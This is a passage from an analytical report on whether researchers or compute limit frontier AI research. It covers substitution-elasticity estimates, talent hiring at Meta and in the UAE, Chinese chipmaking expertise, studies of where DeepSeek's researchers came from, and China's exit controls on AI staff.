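That version of the formula counts every unit of compute equally, however large the models have become. Yet larger models need larger tests, since some methods save more compute at larger scale. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, replacing K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

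The factor x is how many times smaller than the final run an experiment can be and still predict its result. If an experiment one-thousandth the size is enough, x is 1,000. With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

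A made-up company shows how this can happen. Over several years, the price of computation falls to a tenth of what it was while wages stay the same. The company's largest training run and its research compute both grow 100-fold, and its staff doubles. Compute per researcher therefore rises 50-fold after a tenfold change in relative prices, which implies an elasticity of about 1.7.

For near-frontier experiments, however, the same history implies an elasticity of about 0.3. Each experiment now uses 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price per unit, so it costs ten times as much. The company can run only as many as before but has twice as many researchers, so experiments per researcher have halved after a tenfold price increase.

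In both versions, the company shifted its spending from wages to compute. In the first, compute became cheap and the company bought so much more that its compute bill rose. In the second, experiments became expensive, but the company kept paying for them because it couldn't do without them.

Whitfill and Wu do not choose between the versions. They have better data for the first, which gives 2.58. But if that version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and the estimate changed greatly. This is a reason to doubt 2.58, though it doesn't show that zero is right.

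The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies changed it. Wu and Denain later found that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, so everything else took about nine times as much. An error in the ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same over the years, but the available data don't show whether it did.

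The other figures are rough too. The staff numbers include people who do no research. Some wages come from company accounts, others from job advertisements and salary websites. Restricting the data to 2020 and later leaves 16 observations and reduces the first version's estimate from 2.58 to 1.49. A different way of calculating compute prices reduces it to 0.89, which would make researchers and compute complements even in that version. The second version's estimate stays near or below zero in all of these checks.

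In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, described Whitfill and Wu's findings as "inconclusive". Their paper suggests that laboratories give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare what they achieve. That would be expensive, so a cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. For now, the extent to which compute limits frontier research "is not publicly established", according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026).

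### A rival with a tenth of the compute

The formula is still useful for comparing policies because it shows how much the answer changes with σ. Suppose a rival has a tenth of the leader's research compute and the same number of equally good researchers. The leader's compute, labor and research effort each equal 1, and the two inputs have equal weight.

If σ is 1, the rival's research effort is the square root of 0.1, or 0.32. If σ is 2.58, ρ is about 0.61. Raising 0.1 to that power gives 0.244, the average of 0.244 and 1 is 0.622, and raising 0.622 to the power 1/0.61 gives a research effort of 0.46. If σ is 0, effort is 0.10. The leader can then either halve the number of researchers working for the rival or halve the rival's compute again.

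| Elasticity of substitution | Rival's effort at the start | After losing half its researchers | After losing half its compute |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 2.58 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.41 |

At an elasticity of 0, losing half its researchers does not reduce the rival's effort, because it started with ten times as many as its chips could support. Its effort would fall only if it lost more than nine-tenths of them. At 2.58, losing half the researchers reduces effort by 41 percent, while losing half the compute reduces it by only 11 percent. For a leader that has already restricted chips, containing people is therefore worthwhile only if researchers can at least partly replace the missing chips. If they replace them as easily as the higher estimate implies, containing people reduces the rival's effort more than restricting chips further.

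The result also depends on the weights. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, in line with laboratories' spending, and σ is 1, the rival starts at 0.22. Losing half its researchers lowers this to 0.17, while losing half its compute lowers it to 0.14.

The result at an elasticity of 0 also assumes that the rival wants to train models as large as the leader's. Whitfill and Wu's second version measures compute by the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its own final model. A rival content with a model a tenth the size could run as many of these experiments as the leader. It would then have enough experiments for all its researchers, and losing half its researchers would halve its research effort. A laboratory could therefore be limited by its researchers when it builds good small models, even if compute would limit it when it tried to match the largest ones.

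A rival's progress depends on what it learns from the leader as well as on its own research effort. Ho and Whitfill similarly note that laboratories in general benefit from outside research that doesn't appear in their own staff or compute figures.

Recent models of AI progress need a value for how strongly research speed responds to compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that speed rises with the square root of research compute (an exponent of 0.5), as in the example with an elasticity of 1 and equal weights, so quadrupling compute doubles speed. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* finds that its advice changes if the exponent is below 0.31 or above 0.85, and considers both possible on current evidence. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would do research about half as fast as the leader if the exponent were 0.31, and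 about one-seventh as fast if it were 0.85.

### Meta and the United Arab Emirates: chips without enough people

Meta had plenty of chips in 2025 but struggled to build a leading model. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had said in January 2024 that the company would have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year, seven times as many chips as SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek had, though some of Meta's ran its social networks. Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed many developers, and DeepSeek had built stronger open models with much less hardware.

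Zuckerberg recruited people for Meta's AI work. In June Meta agreed to pay about $14 billion for 49 percent of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that only a few people in senior roles could get that much, and that the offers were not simply signing bonuses. Zuckerberg said recruits used to ask how large a team they would run, but AI researchers wanted the fewest people reporting to them and the most GPUs.

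The new unit released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Meta said that its rebuilt training methods could match a Llama 4 model with less than a tenth of the compute, although it acknowledged weaknesses in programming and long tasks. That improvement took a year, and Ho's best guess is that the whole industry improves about tenfold in that time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* includes Meta Superintelligence Labs among five of the world's top frontier developers. The recruits probably helped Meta return to the industry's pace, but it's hard to say how much of the gain was due to them, because Meta was also buying more chips and could learn from other companies' models.

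The United Arab Emirates had money for compute before it had many experienced researchers. In September 2023, a state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, a model with 180 billion parameters trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3 fifteen months later. This was about four and a half times as much as Meta had used for the largest Llama 2 model, yet Falcon scored only slightly higher than Llama 2 on a popular public leaderboard.

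The comparison with V3 is unfair to the Emirati team because methods improved everywhere in those fifteen months. The comparison with Llama 2, which came out only two months before Falcon, is better evidence that a less experienced team got less out of its compute. In 2025 the Emirates announced plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, with American companies as major users. The same year, an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, a reasoning model it had built on an Alibaba base model. A country can buy or rent chips faster than it can train a team to use them, but it can also build on another team's model.

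### What high pay proves

Meta's offers show that a few researchers were worth a great deal to Meta. How much a researcher is worth to an employer depends partly on how many chips the employer has. Suppose a researcher finds a way to cut the compute needed for research by 5 percent. That would save Anthropic about $205 million a year, based on its 2025 research compute budget of $4.1 billion. It would save MiniMax about $7 million, based on its budget of $141 million over a year. The same person is therefore worth nearly 30 times as much to Anthropic, and enormous pay at a company with many chips is to be expected if researchers and chips are most useful together.

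Pay also reflects how few people can do this work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* puts the number of researchers relevant to frontier development in the thousands or tens of thousands. Training more researchers takes years, so a sudden rise in demand increases their pay long before it increases their number. Liang expected the shortage to last only two or three years.

Some of the money also buys knowledge of competitors' experiments, which Meta would pay for even if talented researchers were plentiful. Hiring someone away from OpenAI may hurt OpenAI too.

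Meta could afford to outbid everyone for researchers because these packages are small next to the cost of the chips the researchers would use. If Meta had given 50 people $100 million each over four years, it would have paid them $1.25 billion a year, less than 2 percent of the roughly $70 billion it invested in 2025, mostly in data centers and servers.

A Chinese laboratory with few chips would usually lose such a bidding war. But market pay may understate how much that laboratory depends on its best researchers. Anthropic can make up for a missing 5 percent efficiency gain by spending about $205 million more on compute, but a laboratory that can't get more chips at any price doesn't have that option.

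## Chipmaking engineers: where a shortage of chips is a shortage of expertise

A country that can't buy advanced chips has to learn to make them. China has spent heavily on this, and between 2021 and 2024 it imported about 180 machines that print circuits, but its factories still make few good AI chips. They lack some of the equipment, and they lack experience that people can gain at only a handful of foreign companies. A chip embargo can therefore expose a shortage of expertise among chipmaking engineers, who may never have trained an AI model.

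### What is hard about making an AI chip

A chip factory, or fab, makes many chips at once on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For weeks, machines repeatedly deposit thin layers of material, print a pattern on them with light, etch away what isn't needed and inspect the result. The industry labels each generation of chips in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for newer ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, began producing 7 nm chips in 2018 and is now at 2 nm. SMIC, the most advanced Chinese maker of processors, has produced 7 nm chips since July 2021.

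*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) describes the two kinds of printing machine that matter most. Immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines focus light through a layer of very pure water. They can make 7 nm chips if the fab prints the finest layers in several passes. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines print finer patterns, and TSMC's newer generations depend on them. Only the Dutch company ASML has developed a commercial EUV machine, which has more than 100,000 components, and nobody has sold one to a customer in China.

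Even with the right machines, a chipmaker may find that many of the chips on a wafer don't work. The share that do work is called the yield. CSIS estimates that a wafer holds about 80 processor dies for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and a source told it that SMIC's yield was 20 percent, or 16 fully working dies. Each Ascend 910C needs two dies, and about a quarter of the assembled chips fail in packaging, so one wafer produces about six chips. At the 41.5 percent yield that TSMC achieved for Nvidia's processors in 2020, the same wafer would produce about 12. Engineers who found the causes of the defects could therefore raise output as much as a second factory would.

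Defects reduce yield most for large chips, because they occur at random and a bigger chip is more likely to contain one. SMIC's yield on smaller phone processors was between 50 and 70 percent. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield on AI chips had risen to about 40 percent, but CSIS's sources said it was still 20 percent.

AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, made of memory chips stacked on top of each other and placed close to the processor. Chinese companies are learning to make it, but Huawei has also bought foreign components without gaining the expertise to make them. It stockpiled at least a year's supply of the memory, mostly from Samsung, before American restrictions took effect in December 2024. It also used shell companies to get more than 2 million Ascend dies from TSMC.

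Much of that expertise is tacit. A manual can list the settings for each machine, but people learn to recognize unusual faults by dealing with them on a working production line. When a wafer comes out faulty, an engineer has to work out which of hundreds of steps went wrong. Low and colleagues point out that a less experienced team may not be able to tell whether the fault lies in the printing machine or somewhere else. In a small 2021 CSET survey that they cite, seven experts rated people with technical know-how as the most important bottleneck for China's makers of chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, access to blueprints and the chance to inspect chipmaking machines combined.

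Engineers learn faster at fabs that produce more. CSIS explains that technicians and engineers improve yield by experimenting and observing the results, so a shortage of machines slows their learning, much as a shortage of chips limits what AI researchers can learn.

### Liang Mong-song's move to SMIC

Liang Mong-song's career shows how valuable this experience can be. He worked at TSMC for nearly 20 years and, according to AppleInsider, was one of the main developers of its FinFET process, which builds transistors as upright fins instead of flat ones. He left in 2009 after TSMC passed him over for promotion to head of all its research and development, and he later became chief technology officer of Samsung's System LSI group.

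TSMC sued him. A Taiwanese court ruled that he had given Samsung trade secrets, relying on outside experts' comparison of the two companies' manufacturing processes, according to 9to5Mac's *Trade secrets stolen from TSMC helped Samsung win Apple’s A9 chip business*. In August 2015, six years after he left TSMC, Taiwan's Supreme Court barred him from working for Samsung until the end of the year. It also forbade him to disclose information about TSMC's research staff, so that Samsung could not use it to recruit them, according to TIPLO's *TSCM Wins Case Against Former Exec for Leaking Trade Secrets to Samsung* (2015).

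He joined SMIC in 2017 and brought other engineers with him. Low and colleagues write that he raised the yield of its 14 nm process from 3 to 95 percent in less than a year. With the same number of wafers, that would produce about 32 times as many working chips. The 95 percent can't be compared with the 20 percent for Huawei's AI chips, because the process was older and the chip size isn't given. Still, SMIC produced 7 nm chips only about three years after TSMC.

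Business Next, a Taiwanese publication, concludes from his career that people matter more than EUV machines, and says he pushed Samsung past TSMC almost single-handedly. His time at SMIC supports only part of this. SMIC already had ASML's immersion machines and American tools, and he and his engineers got much more out of them. But SMIC could not buy an EUV machine. Even with its experienced leader still in place, it had no viable yield at 5 nm five years after its first 7 nm chips, according to Low and colleagues.

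Very few people had led the development of a FinFET process when he joined SMIC, so he would have been hard to replace. Governments had little influence over him, however. TSMC had the best chance to keep him in 2009, when nobody could have known that his departure would matter to China's AI industry. SMIC would probably keep much of the benefit if he left now, because its engineers have learned from working with him.

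Taiwan has since become much stricter about leaks. In April 2026 a court sentenced Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, to ten years in prison for leaking 2 nm technology to the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, according to The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak* (2026). The court convicted him under both the National Security Act and the Trade Secrets Act. Such sentences may deter engineers from handing over confidential information, but it is harder to prosecute someone who takes only general skill and experience to a new employer.

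### The American rule on people

In October 2022 the United States restricted engineers directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) announced that "U.S. persons" needed a license to support the production of advanced chips in China, even if American export rules did not otherwise cover the goods. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and anyone living in the United States. "Support" meant shipping equipment or other items, arranging such shipments, or servicing equipment. BIS would normally refuse a license, but it would consider applications involving fabs owned by American or allied companies case by case. It expected the main requirement to add only five applications a year.

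Fortune (2022) reported that these were the first American export controls on China to extend to people, and that they could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. Jeong's *What about US export controls* cites a Wall Street Journal count of 43 Americans in senior positions at 16 Chinese chip companies. The rule also affected the technicians whom American toolmakers sent to Chinese fabs.

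Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance, and the technicians who provide it left first. The China Project's *Your phones and cars aren't going to work the same* (2022) reported that American toolmakers withdrew their support staff from virtually all the Chinese fabs they served, including those of SMIC and the memory makers YMTC and CXMT. Semiconductor Digest described a wave of resignations by Americans at Chinese chip companies, including senior managers. Bloomberg (2022) reported that SMIC's shares fell 9.3 percent in three days and that an analyst halved his estimate of its 2023 growth.

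Some departures went further than the rule required. YMTC asked employees who were American citizens or green-card holders to leave, but BIS then clarified that the restrictions did not cover administrative or clerical work, as TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* reported. The restrictions applied to people who authorized or carried out shipments of equipment for advanced chips, or who serviced that equipment.

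Other companies found ways to keep their people. AMEC, a Shanghai maker of etching machines, said its research and production were normal, according to the South China Morning Post. Its founder, Gerald Yin, was an American citizen who had spent years at Silicon Valley toolmakers. Shen later reported that two other American citizens had left AMEC's list of core technical staff, reducing it from nine people to seven, but remained employees. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) confirms that Yin gave up his American citizenship and became a Chinese national again. Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, noted that the company gave no reason. If Yin did it because of the rule, the rule led him to give up his citizenship rather than his position as AMEC's chairman.

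The lasting effect of losing foreign technicians is hard to measure because the same controls also cut off equipment, but the loss did not stop SMIC from making 7 nm chips. By 2025, Chinese tools made up 35 percent of the chipmaking equipment used in the country, according to DIGITIMES's *News tagged AMEC*. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, found that Chinese toolmakers were strong in etching and deposition but made only about five lithography machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

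The foreign technicians were scarce in October 2022 because they knew the American tools better than anyone else in the fabs. Washington could also reach them easily, since they or their employers were subject to American law, so the rule was unusually effective at removing people quickly. But it could work this way only once, and it gave Chinese companies a strong reason to train replacements without American passports.

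### The former ASML engineers in Shenzhen

China has also recruited people who know how to build chipmaking machines. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) described a prototype EUV machine that former ASML engineers had finished in early 2025 in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. People with knowledge of the project said that reverse-engineering ASML's machines would have been nearly impossible without these engineers.

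An EUV machine fires lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second. This turns the tin into plasma at about 200,000 degrees Celsius, which gives off extreme ultraviolet light. Mirrors that take months to make then focus the light. Scientists know the basic approach from decades of published research. The veterans could also help with getting all the parts to work together, and they knew which approaches ASML had tried and abandoned.

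China began recruiting chip experts abroad aggressively in 2019, offering help buying a home and signing bonuses that started at $420,000 to $700,000. The team in Shenzhen included recently retired engineers who had been born in China. One recruit received an identity card in a false name and recognized former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Even $700,000 is less than 1 percent of the largest packages Meta reportedly offered AI researchers. The difference is probably a poor measure of which group is scarcer, since several rich companies compete for AI researchers, while ASML is the only established employer for people who build complete EUV machines.

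ASML had little power to stop them, because European privacy laws limit how far it can track former employees and it can't easily enforce confidentiality agreements in China. In 2019 it won $845 million in damages from a former engineer accused of stealing trade secrets. He filed for bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with government support, according to court documents.

China is also trying to pass on what the veterans know. Around 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines, and get bonuses if they succeed. A camera above each desk records the work. The graduates get practice, and the recordings preserve at least some of the skill that only one person would otherwise have. The longer this continues, the less a foreign government would gain by persuading the original engineers to leave.

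Their experience could not replace missing parts, though. The prototype uses parts from old ASML machines and from Japan's Nikon and Canon. It is much larger than ASML's machines because the team needed more power. It also performs worse, largely because the researchers have struggled to get optics like those Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML. A Chinese institute eventually got the EUV light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

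In August 2026, James said the prototype had still produced no chips. In October the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed a separate EUV light source that it said used 90 percent Chinese components. The source produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while commercial EUV machines use sources of 250 watts or more. The company promised a commercial product in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), the South Korean specialist Ahn Jin-ho recalled that China had announced a domestic DUV machine a few years earlier, but said he had yet to hear of anyone using it in mass production.

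The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Low and colleagues expect commercial production much later. They compare the prototype with the demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. TSMC began making 5 nm chips commercially with ASML's machines in 2020, 12 to 14 years later. The same pace from 2025 would put China at that stage between 2037 and 2039. Another of their methods, based on the 23 years that the whole industry needed, gives 2038 to 2044.

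These forecasts can be compatible with the government's target, because a few working chips are far easier to make than millions. China could also move faster than ASML did, because it has heavy state funding and a proven design to copy. ASML tried making its plasma from xenon before switching to tin, and China can start with tin. Nobody has estimated how many years the former ASML engineers saved China.

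### Machines, parts and homegrown engineers

The best evidence that equipment can matter more than people comes from SMIC. At the end of 2024 it had more than enough lithography machines for the 20,000 wafers of 7 nm chips it made each month. CSIS's sources said it couldn't expand because it lacked American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement, and that the shortage of inspection and measurement tools also kept its yield low. In early 2025 SMIC bought tools from other Chinese companies that had stockpiled them, and it then expected to reach 50,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. That increase would come mainly from moving machines between Chinese factories. After the move, the size of the building limited production.

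Governments can still control some of the machines that SMIC would need to expand. The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade* argues that Europe's real leverage lies in Dutch licenses for ASML's immersion DUV machines. Low and colleagues write that a shortage of one component can hold back a whole project. Chinese companies, for instance, supply less than 1 percent of the light-sensitive coatings that DUV machines use, and have barely begun work on those for EUV. Former ASML engineers are unlikely to solve that problem, because it requires chemists and years of testing.

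Domestic engineers do eventually learn. In July 2026 China began mass-producing its own immersion DUV machines for delivery to major chipmakers that year, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). EMSNow's *China's Chips Manhattan Project And The Semiconductor Skills Race* describes large doctoral programs in optics, plasma physics and other fields that lithography depends on, and notes that ASML had to hire Chinese nationals because these skills are rare everywhere.

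But learning can take decades. The state-backed company SMEE has worked on DUV machines since 2002 and still struggles to make one that chipmakers will use for a chip's demanding layers. This is partly because engineers improve a machine by seeing how it performs in a working fab, and Chinese fabs preferred ASML's machines when they could get them. Export controls weakened that preference, which may over time help Chinese toolmakers gain the experience they lack.

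Restrictions meant to keep knowledge from leaving a country may also drive home expatriates who have it. Fortune China (2022) reported that more than 1,400 Chinese scholars gave up jobs in the United States in 2021, 22 percent more than the year before. Critics blamed the China Initiative, an American program that investigated scientists suspected of passing technology to China and ended in February 2022. The pandemic may also have contributed, and the figure covers far more than chipmaking. It also predates the rule on US persons, so it isn't evidence of that rule's effect.

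### Chip engineers compared with AI researchers

People who have built a complete EUV machine are probably harder for China to replace than most AI researchers. Several companies train frontier models, researchers publish many of their methods, and DeepSeek built its team largely from recent graduates, who could practice on its own chips. A young Chinese engineer can't practice on an EUV machine at home, because no Chinese fab has one. China may need only a few veterans to start the work, but it can't easily train them itself.

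The Shenzhen project involves thousands of engineers, and China's chip program also needs specialists in memory, optics, etching, chemicals and yield. A foreign government could delay one part of this work by keeping a few people away, but only if China could not soon complete that part without them. SMIC had made its 7 nm chips before the United States restricted American engineers in 2022.

AI researchers and chipmaking engineers also affect AI on very different timescales. A better training method can improve a model within months. If Low and colleagues are right, an engineer who joined the EUV project in 2020 may not help produce AI chips in large numbers until the late 2030s. Keeping such engineers away from the project would do almost nothing to slow the next few generations of Chinese models, but it could delay the point at which China makes enough advanced chips of its own that foreign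 export controls no longer matter.

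## DeepSeek's staff and China's exit controls: how far outsiders can reach the researchers

The work of chipmaking engineers takes years to affect AI, so a foreign government that wanted to slow the progress of Chinese models soon would have to reach the people who train them. It could hire them away from China or keep those already abroad from going home. Two American research groups have traced where these researchers work, and their findings seem to conflict. Most of the DeepSeek authors who spent time in the United States are now in China, but 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who worked in the United States in 2019 are still there.

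### Where DeepSeek's authors have worked

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) covers the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. Zegart and Johnston, writing for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, pieced together the researchers' careers from OpenAlex, a research catalogue that lists authors' institutions. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of the researchers and affiliations for 201. Of those 201 researchers, 111 had studied or worked only at Chinese institutions. Another 49 had spent time at an American institution, 31 of them for just a year. In an update, the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on V3.2 and V4.

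| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever at an American institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

The number of authors grew by 60 percent, but the share who had never left China barely changed. American universities and employers never had a chance to keep the researchers who had never left.

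Not all of the 197 people credited on the V3 paper are researchers. Thirty prepared data, and 17 worked in business or compliance. The 31 people who wrote all five of DeepSeek's early papers, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team, are a better guide to who matters. Nearly all of them worked in research and engineering. They also seem to have more experience abroad than their colleagues. Of the 28 with known affiliations, half had spent part of their careers abroad, and eight had American ties.

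That is hard to reconcile with Liang Wenfeng's remark that nobody on the V2 team had come back from overseas, since everyone in the Key Team is an author of the V2 paper. Liang may not have counted short exchanges. The records also seem to combine different people who share a name. The American institutions in the study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer center in Houston, which are unlikely places to find people who train language models. Zegart and Johnston also list Wang Bingxuan and Wang Peiyi among seven researchers who moved to the United States and stayed. Both belong to the Key Team, and Wang Bingxuan joined Tencent in late 2025.

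The update raises the same doubt. It counts 31 people who wrote all seven papers. They should be the same 31 who wrote all of the first five, because anyone who wrote all seven also wrote those. But only ten of them now appear never to have left China, down from 14. It is more likely that the records changed than that four people went abroad within a year.

Mix-ups like these tend to credit a researcher with someone else's foreign jobs and citations. The true share who never left China is therefore probably above 54 percent. The errors also weaken Zegart and Johnston's conclusion that DeepSeek's staff were more experienced than Liang had suggested. They base that conclusion largely on citations, with a median of 501 for the Key Team and 338 for the researchers listed on OpenAI's o1 report.

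### The researchers who stayed in the United States

*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed researchers who were already in America. It sampled 675 researchers whose papers had been accepted in 2019 by NeurIPS, perhaps the most prestigious AI conference. Of these, 100 had taken their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three had left for other countries. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors.

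The two studies are compatible because they select people differently. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers move to the United States and 900 stay for good. A laboratory in Hangzhou hires 50 of the 100 who went home. Anyone who studies that laboratory will find that all its staff with American experience returned to China, even though nine in ten of the original group stayed in the United States. Zegart and Johnston studied the employees of a Chinese company, so we would expect most of them to have ended up in China. Their figures describe where DeepSeek found its staff, but can't show how well the United States keeps the researchers it attracts.

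The update reports that 70 percent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and that the length of their stay in the United States did not predict whether they returned. The same objection applies to both results, and the second also relies on only 13 people who had spent five years or more there.

Sheehan and Zhuang's method also misses researchers who never went to America, a group they suspect is growing. Between the 2019 and 2022 conferences, the share of sampled authors who came from China rose from 29 percent to nearly half. The share working at Chinese institutions rose from 11 to 28 percent, while the share at American institutions fell from 59 to 42 percent. The United States could keep nearly all the Chinese researchers it already has and still lose ground, because more of the next generation is staying in China.

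A high retention rate can also hide important losses, because losing a tenth of a group matters far more if that tenth includes people who start laboratories. One of the ten who left was Yang Zhilin, who earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Two others took leading roles at large Chinese technology companies.

Reporting from 2026 is similarly mixed. In June, *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) described a growing number of AI researchers going back to China. In October, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey. That ratio seems to compare how many foreigners each country has attracted, so it doesn't contradict Liu, who wrote about Chinese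 researchers going home. China has tried to attract more foreigners with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire them.

### Published rules and anonymous reports

Even researchers who want to leave China may not be free to go. Exit controls require a country's specialists to get state approval before they travel abroad or emigrate. China has long applied them to executives of state companies and scientists in sensitive fields, and it now seems to apply them to staff at private AI companies as well. Two of the relevant regulations are public, but the approval requirement is not, and the evidence for it comes from unnamed sources.

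The first signs were informal, with the Wall Street Journal reporting in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid trips to the United States. In March 2026 Chinese officials barred the chief executive of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese roots and a base in Singapore, from leaving China, according to press reports cited in CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), a note from a Japanese trade-security body. Meta wanted to buy Manus for $2 billion, but Beijing blocked the sale in April.

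On 26 May Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government was requiring founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before going abroad. On 28 September Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. According to the summary of that report in *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), this was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear whether the rule covered the relatives of everyone under restriction. Officials reportedly planned to add more people over time.

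Outlets in several languages repeated these stories but all relied on Bloomberg's sources, so they don't independently confirm them. The accounts also don't include the number of people who need approval. It could be a few dozen founders and chief scientists or several thousand engineers, and a foreign recruiter's prospects depend heavily on which.

The public rules include a regulation on outbound investment that came into force on 1 July 2026. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe it as the first regulation at its legal level to cover such investment systematically. It also restricts the movement of skills, so a company can't avoid an export ban by transferring know-how through its engineers. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* quotes a passage that covers sending technical staff abroad,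 arranging for people to work there, and giving training or technical guidance across borders, when these involve technology that China bars from export.

The second regulation, on exit and entry, took effect on 15 September. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), the commerce ministry and other departments may stop a citizen from leaving who has broken rules on export control or technology trade in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. Most of the other bans in the same article last between six months and three years, but this one has no stated limit. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so might affect national security.

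This regulation did not create the approval system that Bloomberg described. 宋 and 管, also at Han Kun, point out in *841 号令深度解读* (2026) that it adds no general requirement to get permission before leaving. It punishes violations, while the people in Bloomberg's reports need permission even though nobody has accused them of anything. China's immigration authority also insisted that ordinary travelers had nothing to worry about, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026).

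The public rules could still help officials who want to stop a researcher from leaving China. 宋 and 管 expect officials to apply the exit regulation together with the export-control and technology-trade rules. An engineer who had advised a foreign laboratory without a license might then be unable to leave. But the reported ban on Manus's chief executive came six months before the exit regulation took effect, so Beijing evidently didn't need the regulation to stop someone from leaving. CISTEC thinks the main change is that such bans now have a clear legal basis.

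### What the controls show about Beijing's view

Exit controls annoy the entrepreneurs China depends on and give Chinese researchers abroad a reason not to come home. Beijing presumably accepts these drawbacks because it believes that departures would do more harm. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) quotes the consultancy Trivium, which took the September regulation as another sign of how serious China is about keeping technical knowledge from leaving.

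In the same year, Beijing was turning away Nvidia chips that Chinese laboratories badly wanted. It could have reason to keep researchers in and chips out even if it considered chips scarcer than researchers. Refusing chips helps Huawei, while letting researchers go would help nobody in China, and stopping people at the border takes the government little effort.

The controls also cover founders and executives, some of whom have never trained a model. Officials reportedly grew more worried after an American company tried to buy Manus. A founder who moves abroad may take along a company, its investors and its future profits. The controls are therefore good evidence that Beijing wants to keep its AI industry in Chinese hands, but weaker evidence that it sees a few researchers as irreplaceable.

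Whatever the motive, the controls make recruitment from abroad much harder. A high salary offer from an American laboratory won't help if a DeepSeek researcher can't leave China. The controls reportedly extend to relatives too, so a researcher who gets permission to attend a conference is less likely to stay abroad, because their family would still be in China. That leaves recruiters with researchers who are already abroad or too junior for the government to have noticed.

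The second of these groups could grow. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), Bloomberg concluded that Chinese specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers between staying and leaving. Someone who expects to become important enough to face travel restrictions has a reason to leave first. The controls may also help the United States keep the researchers it has. The Australian Institute of International Affairs notes that a scientist who returns to China may lose the freedom to leave again. Sheehan and Zhuang collected their data before Bloomberg's reports, so it can't show whether this risk has deterred anyone from returning.

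### What a laboratory loses when people leave

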